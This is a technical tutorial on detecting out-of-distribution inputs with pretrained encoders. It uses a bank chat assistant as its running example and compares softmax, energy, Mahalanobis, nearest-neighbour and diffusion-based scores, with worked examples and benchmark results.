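# Out-of-distribution detection with frozen and fine-tuned encoders

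## What an out-of-distribution detector does, and what can be trained

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the data a machine-learning system was built for. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, often with high confidence. A detector computes a score for each input, and inputs whose score passes a threshold go to a fallback, such as a human or a reply that the system cannot help. Many recent detectors compute this score from a vector that a large pretrained neural network produces for the input. Developers can leave that network unchanged or train it further, and neither choice is better in general.

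A bank's chat assistant supports a fixed list of intents (requests it can carry out), such as showing a balance, changing a PIN or reporting fraud. Customers don't know the list, so one might ask "how are my sports teams doing". An assistant without a detector picks the nearest intent and replies with, say, an account balance. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected that query from crowd workers for CLINC150, the dataset they present in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It holds 22,500 queries over 150 supported intents and 1,200 that fit none of them. Larson and colleagues consider it worse to answer an unsupported query as if it were supported than to reject a supported one, since a customer who is wrongly turned away can ask again. That ranking is less suitable when a customer is trying to report fraud than when they are making small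 talk.

### From a question to a decision

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an input x into a vector of numbers φ(x), its features. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) tested banking assistants of this kind, using encoders that produce 768 features per question. A score then reduces the features to one number for how anomalous the question is. Some scores measure distance among the features, such as the Mahalanobis distance from the average supported question or the distance to the nearest training examples. Others are computed from the output of a head, a small layer that turns the features into one value per intent.

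The last part of the detector is the threshold, which the builder conventionally sets so that a high fraction of in-distribution (ID) inputs, typically 95%, pass (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023, *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*). This requires no examples of unsupported questions. Zhang and colleagues instead tuned their threshold on a development set that contained unsupported questions, which a new deployment may not have.

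"In-distribution" refers to the task's data, here the questions the bank supports, not the pretraining data. The sports question is therefore OOD even though a text encoder has usually been pretrained on a lot of writing about sport. An encoder can be useful without fine-tuning because pretraining may already have taught it to place sport and banking far apart.

### AUROC and FPR95

A detector's recall, the share of unsupported questions it catches, depends on how readily it rejects. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared two systems on CLINC150. RoBERTa, a 2019 text encoder that they fine-tuned on the task, caught 58.1% of the out-of-scope queries. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general language model that received only the list of intents, caught 85.6%. Their F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of rejections that are right), imply a precision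 of about 98% for RoBERTa and 84% for Claude. So RoBERTa rejected less readily, which may explain part of the gap in recall. RoBERTa was also about 400 times faster, taking 2.4 milliseconds per query against Claude's 981.

AUROC measures how well a detector separates OOD from ID inputs without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three supported (ID) questions score 1, 2 and 5, and two unsupported (OOD) ones score 4 and 6. The unsupported question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

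FPR95 instead fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. A detector can have a good AUROC but a very poor FPR95. Suppose 18 of 20 supported questions score below 1, the other two score 8 and 9, and ten unsupported questions all score 5. Each unsupported question scores higher than 18 of the 20 supported ones, so AUROC is 0.90. But accepting 19 of the 20 supported questions requires a threshold of 8, which also accepts every unsupported question, so FPR95 is 100%.

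Papers also differ on which class counts as positive, so anyone comparing their figures has to check the definition first. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports FAR95, the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example just given, FAR95 is 10%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used image benchmark, also treats OOD as the positive class.

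### Two scores from the classifier's output

If the system already has a trained head, the cheapest scores come from its outputs. Write fᵢ(x) for the head's raw value for intent i, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

A low top softmax probability marks an input as anomalous. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this test as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned against reading the probability as confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits tended to score even higher, so ranking inputs by this probability still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

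The energy score keeps something that softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it as

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

where T is a temperature, usually 1, and high energy marks an anomaly. At T = 1 the two scores are linked by log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ fᵢ(x). Softmax therefore depends only on the differences between logits. With three intents, logits of (9, 2, 1) and (5, −2, −3) both give an MSP of 0.999, but their energies are about −9 and −5.

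Liu and colleagues give a real example of such a pair, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD datasets, replacing the softmax score with energy cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, FPR95 improved but AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

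Neither formula directly measures whether a message fits any supported intent, which is what the bank wants to know. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty about which label applies is different from uncertainty about whether any label applies. A customer's vague remark about a card payment may fit two supported intents equally well, which lowers its MSP even though it belongs to the task. Distance scores fail when new inputs have features similar to those of a known class. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used it to detect dogs. Because the training task did not require telling cats from dogs, their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance. No score can recover a difference that the features do not contain,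 which is the best reason for changing the encoder.

### Near and far, new classes and new styles

The sports question is far-OOD: it differs plainly from anything the bank supports. A request for a banking service that this bank happens not to offer is near-OOD. To test the second kind, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues withheld 27 intents from BANKING77, a set of 13,083 customer-service queries in 77 banking intents that *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced. With ten training examples per supported intent, RoBERTa caught 94.0% of off-topic queries but 79.1% of queries from the withheld intents. Accuracy on supported questions was lower in the near-OOD test too, 59.7% against 70.3%. (These authors write "ID-OOS" for the withheld intents, where ID means "in-domain".)

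Shared vocabulary explains only some of the confusion. A further test on banking queries from CLINC150 blanked out the words that two confusable intents had most in common. One question about when a water bill was due was left with little more than "what day" and "my water", but the model still assigned it to the supported intent for bill balances with a confidence of 0.84.

Images show the same gap. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes. For a model trained on it, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports that the best earlier methods reached an AUROC of about 99% on house numbers and about 85% on CIFAR-10. The near task, CIFAR-10, is also hard for people. The three researchers scored about 96% when they tried it themselves.

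The boundary between near and far is not settled, however. *OpenOOD* (2022) used "near" for data with new classes in a similar style and "far" for data whose style obviously changed too. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5*, sorted the OOD sets for ImageNet, a collection with a thousand varied classes, into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors do worse on that benchmark's near-OOD data partly because the sets were sorted this way.

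*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) usefully treats changes in class and changes in style as independent. Semantic shift introduces new classes, as when a driving system encounters a bicycle for the first time. Covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes their appearance, as when the system runs at night. For the bank, a mortgage enquiry may be a semantic shift, and a balance request full of slang is a covariate shift.

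Whether the detector should flag the slang depends on what the bank wants. The abbreviation OOD is used for two different goals. OOD generalisation aims to classify shifted inputs correctly, whereas OOD detection aims to reject inputs, mostly those from new classes. A classifier that handles shifted inputs well can therefore seem to fail at detection. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and ran it on reviews of businesses. Accuracy was 94.4%, slightly above the 93.8% on film reviews, and MSP separated the two sources with an AUROC of only 57.5%. A language model's measure of how unusual the wording was reached 98.7%. This measure detected the change better, but a system that used it to reject the business reviews would have discarded answers that were nearly all correct.

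*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), offers a workable rule: an input is OOD if the model cannot, or is not meant to, generalise to it. OpenOOD v1.5 accordingly counts a blurred photo of a dog as in-distribution (ID) for a classifier trained to recognise dogs, though a hospital might reasonably reject a blurred scan.

### What can be trained, and on what data

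The smallest intervention leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The builder runs the training questions through the encoder once and fits a score to the resulting features. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) built such a detector in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, using a frozen encoder with 22 million parameters. The detector splits each intent's examples into two clusters, fits a boundary around each cluster and rejects any question that falls outside every boundary. Xu, Kang and Lü report improvements in out-of-scope F1 of 0.85% to 17.12% over earlier methods.

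A head trained on frozen features learns which features matter for telling intents apart, but it cannot add information that the encoder left out. Partial fine-tuning changes some of the encoder's weights, or trains a small set of extra weights alongside the original ones, as low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does. Xu and colleagues use LoRA for the models that identify the intent once a question has passed the gate, so a single system can mix frozen and adapted parts. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Training from scratch skips pretraining, so the encoder learns only from the task's own data.

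Fort and colleagues illustrated three of these options with two CIFAR-100 classes and one OOD class, automobiles. In a network trained from scratch, the classes overlapped and automobiles got low anomaly scores. A frozen pretrained encoder separated the classes but not the anomaly scores, and full fine-tuning separated both. Fine-tuned encoders of this kind reached an AUROC of 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Frozen encoders have since narrowed the gap. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports 94.3% on the same task with a newer frozen encoder and no class labels. Because the encoders differ, comparing the two figures does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

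The options depend on the available data. A bank may have only unlabelled ID data, such as logs of questions it handled successfully. It may also have ID labels, which give the intent of each question, or example outliers, which are questions known to be unsupported. The table shows typical uses of each.

| What changes | Unlabelled ID data | ID labels | Example outliers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
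| Score only | Distance from the overall mean or from neighbours | Distance from the nearest intent | Choice of score and threshold |
| Head | One-class boundary | Intent classifier with MSP or energy | Extra "unsupported" class |
| Part or all of the encoder | Continued pretraining or contrastive training | Training to classify intents | Outlier exposure |
| Everything, from scratch | Contrastive training | Classifier trained on the task alone | The same, with outliers in the loss |

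A detector with a frozen encoder may still need labels. Xu and colleagues' gate needs intent labels to form its clusters, while Barkley and colleagues' gate does not. Neighbouring fields also differ in their use of class labels. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that anomaly and novelty detection usually treat normal data as a single class, whereas open-set recognition must also assign known inputs to the right class.

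Example outliers look like the most valuable of the three, but their value is the easiest to misjudge. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, calls training with a labelled outlier class an upper bound "of sorts", because it presumes that the builder knows the OOD distribution in advance. Training on a few outliers may even work worse than training on none. On CLINC150, Larson and colleagues found that BERT, an older text encoder, caught 52.3% of out-of-scope queries with a threshold on its top probability, but only 40.3% when they trained it on 100 such queries as an extra class. When they trained it on 250, it caught 59.2%. The threshold also depended on outliers, since they chose it on validation data that included 100 of them. Collecting the outliers took work too. Only about 69% of the queries that workers wrote to be out of scope really were, and sorting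 them took someone who knew all 150 intents.

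## Building a detector on frozen features

Because example outliers are hard to collect, it makes sense to begin with a detector that needs none, built on a frozen encoder and in-distribution (ID) data. For the bank's assistant, the work goes like this:

1. Choose an encoder, the layer to read, and a way of pooling that layer's output into one vector.
2. Run the supported questions through the encoder once and store their features.
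3. Fit a score to most of the stored features. For a Mahalanobis score, this means computing a mean and a covariance matrix.
4. Score the supported questions left out of step 3, and set the threshold so that the desired share of them, typically 95%, pass.
5. Process each new question in exactly the same way, and send it to the fallback if its score exceeds the threshold.

Pooling is necessary because most current encoders are transformers, which output one vector per token (a piece of a word or a patch of an image). For text, Barkley and colleagues average a question's token vectors, leaving out the padding added to bring short questions up to a common length. For images, they use the vector of the CLS token, an extra token that represents the whole input.

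Step 5 requires identical processing because encoders also react to differences unrelated to content. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they look blurred when enlarged to an encoder's input size, and a detector could tell them from sharper photographs by the blur alone. In their tests on small images, Barkley and colleagues therefore shrank every image to the same low resolution before enlarging it.

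### Mahalanobis distance, with and without labels

Let z = φ(x) be the features of an input, and z₁, …, zₙ those of the ID training examples. The label-free score uses only their mean μ and covariance matrix C:

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ + λI

S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

S(z) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The term λI adds a small constant to the variance in every direction, so C has an inverse even if the training features do not vary at all in some direction. Barkley and colleagues set λ to 0.0001.

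Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean (0,0) and variances 4 and 0.25, and ignore λ. The point (4,0) is four units, or two standard deviations, from the mean, so its squared distance is 4²/4 = 4. The point (0,2) is only two units from the mean, but ID data hardly vary in that direction, so it is four standard deviations out and its squared distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

The same holds for any number of features. If aᵢ is how far z lies from the mean along the i-th principal direction of the data, and vᵢ is the variance in that direction, then S(z) = Σᵢ aᵢ²/vᵢ, so directions with little variance get the most weight. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tested how much each direction contributes. Some image encoders came close to their best FPR95 with only a few high-variance directions, others needed most of the directions, and one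 did best with mainly low-variance ones. Keeping only the highest-variance directions, a common way to save memory, can therefore discard the ones that help detect OOD inputs.

With labels, each intent c can have its own mean μ_c. The class-conditional score pools the spread around these means into one shared matrix and takes the distance to the nearest mean:

C_w = (1/n) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (zᵢ − μ_c)(zᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ

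S_class(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ C_w⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) uses this score for dialogue systems and describes the distance to the centre of all the data as the alternative when labels are missing.

An example with a single feature shows what labels add. Suppose two equally common intents have means −3 and 3, each with variance 1, so the overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. The label-free score is 0, the most normal score possible, for a question midway between the intents, and 9/10 for a question at the exact centre of an intent. The class-conditional score ranks them correctly, giving 9 to the first question and 0 to the second. Real encoders have hundreds of features, so a new intent will often differ from the supported intents in a direction other than the one that separates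 those intents from each other. The label-free score can then still detect it.

A third version, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the label-free distance from the class-conditional one. Janiak and colleagues found that it helped most with encoders that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and sometimes made them perform as well as their fine-tuned counterparts. Across twelve encoders whose training included ImageNet's labels, the relative and ordinary versions had the same average FPR95, 37.2%. The relative version is therefore worth trying on a frozen encoder if the ID data have labels.

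### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A Mahalanobis score assumes that the features form one ellipsoidal cloud, or one per class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops this assumption. Its nearest-neighbour (kNN) score first scales each feature vector to length 1 and then measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

u = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

r_k(x) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

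Here u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest scaled training vector. The score needs no labels, and it can flag a question in a gap between intents because few training examples lie nearby.

With k = 1, one odd question in the training logs makes any query near it look normal. But if k exceeds the number of training examples for an intent, the k-th neighbour has to come from another intent, and questions about the rare intent start to look anomalous. CLINC150 has 100 training queries per intent, but a bank's logs may hold thousands of balance requests and only a handful of questions about a lost card abroad. The detector must also store and search the features of all its training examples, whereas a Mahalanobis detector keeps only the means and one matrix.

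### Setting the threshold

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set the threshold for kNN scores from ID data by sorting the n ID distances in ascending order and taking the one at position n(1 − α), where α is the chosen share of ID inputs that the detector may reject. With 2,000 distances and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 1,900th distance.

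That study computes the distances on the reference data themselves. This is reasonable for kNN as long as no example counts as its own neighbour, but it can make Mahalanobis distances far too small, because the mean and covariance are estimated from those same examples. For example, CLINC150 has 15,000 training questions, and one of the encoders discussed below gives each question 2,560 features. If the features were exactly Gaussian and λ negligible, the training questions would have an average squared distance of 2,560, and new questions from the same distribution would average about 3,090. A threshold that accepted 95% of the training questions would then reject nearly all new ones, including supported ones. Computing the distances on held-out questions avoids this problem.

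The threshold determines how many supported questions the assistant rejects. If customers ask 10,000 supported questions a day, accepting 95% of them means 500 needless rejections, and accepting 99% means 100. Accepting 99% may also let through more unsupported questions, but the bank cannot measure how many more without examples of them.

### Which layer to read

A transformer computes features in layers, and a detector could use the features from any of them. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) compared all twelve layers of BERT, using a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples, to turn each layer's features into a score. One test used sentences from film reviews (SST) as ID data and text from four other collections, including news posts and image captions, as OOD data. The other used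 CLINC150's supported queries as ID data and its unsupported queries as OOD data.

The best layer differed between the two tests. On film reviews, the top layer was best, with an AUROC of 0.927 using the CLS token and 0.817 using the average of all tokens. The ninth layer scored 0.507 with averaging, no better than chance. On CLINC150, the bottom layer was best with averaging (0.646) and the seventh was best with the CLS token (0.623). Earlier work cited in the study found that low layers mostly capture surface features such as wording, middle layers capture syntax, and high layers capture meaning. OOD inputs may differ from the training data in any of these, and someone building a detector without example outliers does not know which.

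Xu, Ren and colleagues avoid choosing by using all the layers. They begin with the idea of a small ellipsoid that encloses nearly all the ID data, in the combined features of every layer. With twelve layers of 768 features each, the ellipsoid's matrix would have about 85 million entries, too many to optimise directly. They ignore correlations between layers, so the squared distance becomes a sum with one term per layer. For each layer ℓ they then use the ordinary mean μ_ℓ and covariance C_ℓ of its features f_ℓ(x), which leaves only one weight per layer to learn:

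M_ℓ(x) = (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ)ᵀ C_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ)

score(x) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

Each question thus becomes twelve Mahalanobis distances, and a linear one-class support vector machine learns the weights w_ℓ from ID data. Setting every weight to zero minimises the objective as printed, so an implementation needs an extra constraint to rule that out, such as requiring the weights to sum to 1.

On CLINC150, this raised BERT's AUROC from 0.646 for the best single layer to 0.767, and RoBERTa's from 0.599 to 0.786. RoBERTa had been the worse encoder and became the better one, so a builder who compares encoders using a weak score may pick the wrong one.

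The gain may not have come from combining layers, because the single-layer detectors did not use Mahalanobis distance and the comparison therefore changes two things at once. With twelve Euclidean distances in place of the Mahalanobis ones, BERT's AUROC fell to 0.553. When Barkley and colleagues later applied one label-free Mahalanobis distance to one averaged BERT vector, they got 0.791, better than the twelve-layer version. Their result on film reviews was also better, at 0.965 against 0.933. Most of the benefit probably came from the covariance matrix, so a single layer with a good scoring function is a sensible place to start.

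All of these methods fail on some of the same queries. Every detector that Xu, Ren and colleagues compared accepted the unsupported query "what oil is best for chicken", probably because CLINC150 has a supported intent for recipes. Podolskiy and colleagues saw similar errors even after fine-tuning. Their detector accepted a request to read out a friend's text message, although the supported intent covers only sending messages.

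### When feature length gets in the way

Encoder accuracy is a poor guide to how well a Mahalanobis detector will work. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the class-conditional score with two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of images checked to contain no ImageNet classes. A SwinV2 with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of only 31.3%.

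Müller and Hein trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the vectors within a class would have nearly the same length, because random variation averages out over so many features. In the SwinV2 model, lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Inputs with short feature vectors got low anomaly scores whether or not they were ID. Plain or single-colour images tend to produce short vectors, which explains why Mahalanobis detectors can miss inputs that look obviously wrong to a person. On one encoder, the detector failed 14 of 17 tests with synthetic images of this kind (an FPR95 of at least 10% counted as failure).

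Their fix is to divide every feature vector by its length, φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, before computing the means and covariance, and to normalize each new input's feature vector the same way. The encoder that had failed 14 tests then failed none, and the SwinV2 model's FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, matching the vision transformer's. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for kNN.

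Normalisation made three of the 44 models worse. Two of them were vision transformers trained with a particular recipe, whose feature lengths already roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions. On the larger of these, FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. A builder can check for this without OOD data by sampling from the fitted Gaussians and comparing the samples' lengths with those of the real features. If the real lengths vary much more than the sampled ones, normalisation is likely to help. The check is especially worthwhile for an encoder that wasn't trained on the task's labels, because most of the 44 models were ImageNet classifiers tested with ImageNet as the ID data.

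Janiak and colleagues make the amount of normalisation adjustable by dividing features by ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves them unchanged and β = 1 gives them all length 1. They choose β from ID data by looking for a turning point in the product of two quantities: the number of directions in which features vary locally, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. Averaged over the same twelve encoders, FPR95 was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen β. The average gain over full normalisation is only 0.7 points, but the method avoids most of the harm that full normalisation does in exceptional cases. On one large vision transformer, full normalisation raised FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen β kept it at 25.3%. The method needs labels to compute the variance within classes.

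### Larger encoders without labels

Barkley and colleagues (May 2026) studied how well a detector can perform with a frozen encoder and no labels. They tested 59 pairings of an encoder with a task, 51 on images and 8 on text. They chose two detectors that work differently. The label-free Mahalanobis distance summarises all the features with a single mean and covariance, while ReSCOPED examines the density of ID features around each input.

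ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model on the frozen features. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and in doing so it learns s(z), the direction in which the data become denser most quickly. The detector computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z)) measures how sharply the density curves around z. If the features followed a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, s(z) would be −z and κ(z) would be d, so T(z) would equal ‖z‖²/d. Almost all samples from such a distribution have a T close to 1. A point at the exact centre has a T of 0, which is also unusual in high dimensions. ReSCOPED therefore estimates how T is distributed over the ID data and flags values that are rare, whether high or low.

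The diffusion model has about 8 million parameters and trains in two minutes on one GPU. Barkley and colleagues chose its noise level once, on the task of separating house numbers from faces, and kept it for every other task. The levels that worked best fell in a similar range across all 59 pairings.

The table gives AUROC for the harder image tests and for text. The image encoder is Meta's DINOv3 in small (S), base (B) and large (L) versions. The ID images come from 200 ImageNet classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets. Qwen3 is a family of language models from Alibaba, here with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

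| Frozen encoder | Tests | Label-free Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | SSB-hard / NINCO | 0.714 / 0.700 | 0.617 / 0.612 |
| DINOv3-B | SSB-hard / NINCO | 0.795 / 0.800 | 0.829 / 0.838 |
| DINOv3-L | SSB-hard / NINCO | 0.865 / 0.908 | 0.855 / 0.910 |
| BERT | CLINC150 / film reviews | 0.791 / 0.965 | 0.815 / 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | CLINC150 / film reviews | 0.856 / 0.939 | 0.856 / 0.764 |
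| Qwen3-1.7B | CLINC150 / film reviews | 0.867 / 0.934 | 0.861 / 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | CLINC150 / film reviews | 0.903 / 0.951 | 0.900 / 0.949 |

On the image tests, both detectors improved with encoder size, and the average gap between them shrank from 0.093 with the small encoder to 0.037 with the base one and 0.005 with the large one. Mahalanobis was ahead with the small encoder and ReSCOPED with the base one. On film reviews, the gap fell from 0.175 with the smallest Qwen3 to 0.002 with the largest. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders scale.

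One possible explanation is that features become more Gaussian as encoders grow, since on standard Gaussian data T equals the Mahalanobis score divided by d. Barkley and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation. In their plots for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis scores of ID images spread out as the encoder grew, but those of OOD images moved outwards even further.

Larger encoders did not help on every test. With Mahalanobis distance, moving from the small to the large DINOv3 raised AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.864 to 0.970, but lowered it against house numbers from 0.997 to 0.983. Newer encoders were not always better. At the base size, the older DINOv2 beat DINOv3 on CIFAR-100 (0.952 against 0.923) but did much worse on house numbers (0.829 against 0.990). On film reviews, the older BERT with a Mahalanobis score beat every Qwen3 model, and the all-layer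 detector of Xu, Ren and colleagues reached 0.998 with a frozen RoBERTa. CLINC150 is the more relevant test for the bank, and larger encoders clearly did better on it.

If the assistant already runs on a language model, the detector can reuse that model's features. The detector needs only the vectors the model computes while processing the full prompt, a stage called prefill, so the assistant can reject a question before generating any words. On Qwen3-4B, with 2,560 features and an NVIDIA 4090 graphics card, ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds. Barkley and colleagues also scored questions token by token as they came in. Scores based on the first few tokens were unstable, so it is safer to wait for the full question.

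### Does the choice of detector still matter?

Barkley and colleagues compared two detectors, but on images they reported only AUROC, which can hide large differences in how many OOD inputs get through. In *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (October 2026), Marković, Heins and colleagues trained three kinds of head on identical frozen features from DINOv3-Huge, a larger version of Barkley and colleagues' image encoder. They scored all three by maximum softmax probability (MSP). The table gives FPR95, a stricter measure than AUROC, averaged over ten training runs.

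| Head | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 3.2% | 3.7% | 27.6% |
| Variational Bayesian last layer | 2.6% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| IBProbit | 0.8% | 1.6% | 17.9% |

Since the features were the same, the differences come entirely from the heads.

IBProbit, the method that the study introduces, keeps track of how uncertain each of the head's weights is. It divides all the class scores for an input by

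s(z) = √(1 + q‖z‖² + zᵀVz)

where z is the feature vector with a constant 1 appended, V is the covariance of the head's weights, and q is a setting that controls how quickly older training data lose influence. If an input's features point in a direction that the training data rarely covered, V is large in that direction. The class scores then shrink and the top probability falls.

The term zᵀVz is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. In ordinary linear regression with unit noise, it equals (1 + D²)/n, where D² is the label-free squared distance with λ = 0. IBProbit's version also has a prior and discounts older data, but it still adds a measure of distance to a score that otherwise depends only on the classifier's output. This may explain the advantage, although the heads also learned different weights and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

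These results are consistent with the tables from Barkley and colleagues, whose detectors used no labels, but they limit what those tables can show. With strong encoders, two very different label-free detectors can reach nearly the same AUROC, but that does not make detectors in general interchangeable, particularly when the main concern is the OOD inputs a detector misses. Müller and Hein's results support this. On the most accurate of their 44 models, FPR95 was 27.0% with MSP, 25.8% with kNN, 19.7% with Mahalanobis distance and 17.7% after normalisation.

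Trained heads also have more settings to get wrong. Marković and colleagues chose each head's settings by its loss on ID validation data, averaged over two consecutive evaluations. When they averaged over five instead, the search picked a much smaller q for IBProbit, and its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers tripled, which removed nearly all of its lead over the variational head. A builder without OOD examples could not have noticed this. A label-free Mahalanobis detector has little to tune beyond the layer, λ and normalisation, so it is a good first baseline even when labels are available.

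## Testing whether the frozen features are enough

A frozen baseline can miss unsupported questions because its features may not distinguish them from supported ones, or because the score may not capture a difference that the features do contain. Only the first problem requires a different encoder.

If the encoder maps a supported question x and an unsupported question x′ to the same vector, so that φ(x) = φ(x′), then any score S computed from that vector gives S(φ(x)) = S(φ(x′)), and no threshold can accept one question and reject the other. Exact matches are rare, but if the two kinds of question produce the same distribution of features, every score has an AUROC of 0.5. Fine-tuning can still help because it retrains the encoder on the original questions, which contain the words whose meaning the frozen encoder discarded.

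In other cases, the two kinds of question have different features, but the score also adds up larger, irrelevant variation, which hides the difference. A better score may reveal the difference, and so may fine-tuning, if it suppresses that variation.

### An example with one feature

Let two equally common intents have feature means of −1 and +1, and let every question from a new, unsupported intent land at 0.

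Suppose first that the variance within each supported intent is 0.01. The new intent lies at the overall mean, so it again gets the most normal label-free Mahalanobis score possible. Its class-conditional score is (0 − 1)²/0.01 = 100, while 95% of supported questions score below about 4. Using labels therefore solves the problem without any change to the encoder. A kNN score on the unscaled feature would also work, even without labels.

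Now suppose the variance within each intent is 1. The class-conditional distance of the new intent is only 1, and a threshold that accepts 95% of supported questions would be about 2.7, so the detector accepts the new intent. A density score would not flag it either, since supported questions are slightly more common around 0 than around −1 or +1. If fine-tuning reduces the variance to 0.01 and leaves the three means where they were, the distance rises to 100. Multiplying the feature by 0.1 would also reduce the variance to 0.01, but it would bring the means closer together and leave the distance at 1. Training has to remove variation unrelated to the intent, such as how politely the customer writes, and it needs information beyond this one feature to do so.

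However, nothing in ordinary classification training keeps the new intent at 0, because the loss includes only supported questions. If training moves the new intent to +1, its distance is 0 and the detector misses it. This is roughly what happened in the test by Li and colleagues, where the dogs' features landed among those of the cats.

### How much is missing and how much is masked

Li and colleagues also tried to measure the two kinds of error in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell ID features from OOD features, and tested it on new examples of both. A real detector has no OOD examples to train on, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as the highest any score on those features could reach, and count the gap between it and 1 as missing information.

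To estimate the masked part, they found the main directions of variation in the ID and OOD features together, then computed the Mahalanobis score using only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis score and the oracle, so masking caused most of their avoidable error.

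A builder can't copy this selection, because it uses the OOD data. The best directions also differ from one kind of OOD input to another. When Li and colleagues kept the 32 directions that suited ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet, detection improved on that set but got worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. The missing part shrank only slowly as encoders got larger, and even the largest DINOv2 model had more than 5% missing on ImageNet-OOD.

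Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, which is too strong a claim when the oracle is a linear classifier. In the one-feature example with variance 0.01, a linear classifier would have an AUROC of about 0.5 because supported questions lie on both sides of the new intent, even though the class-conditional distance separates them from it perfectly. A linear boundary usually works much better with hundreds of features, but the oracle's error is still an upper estimate of the information missing from the features.

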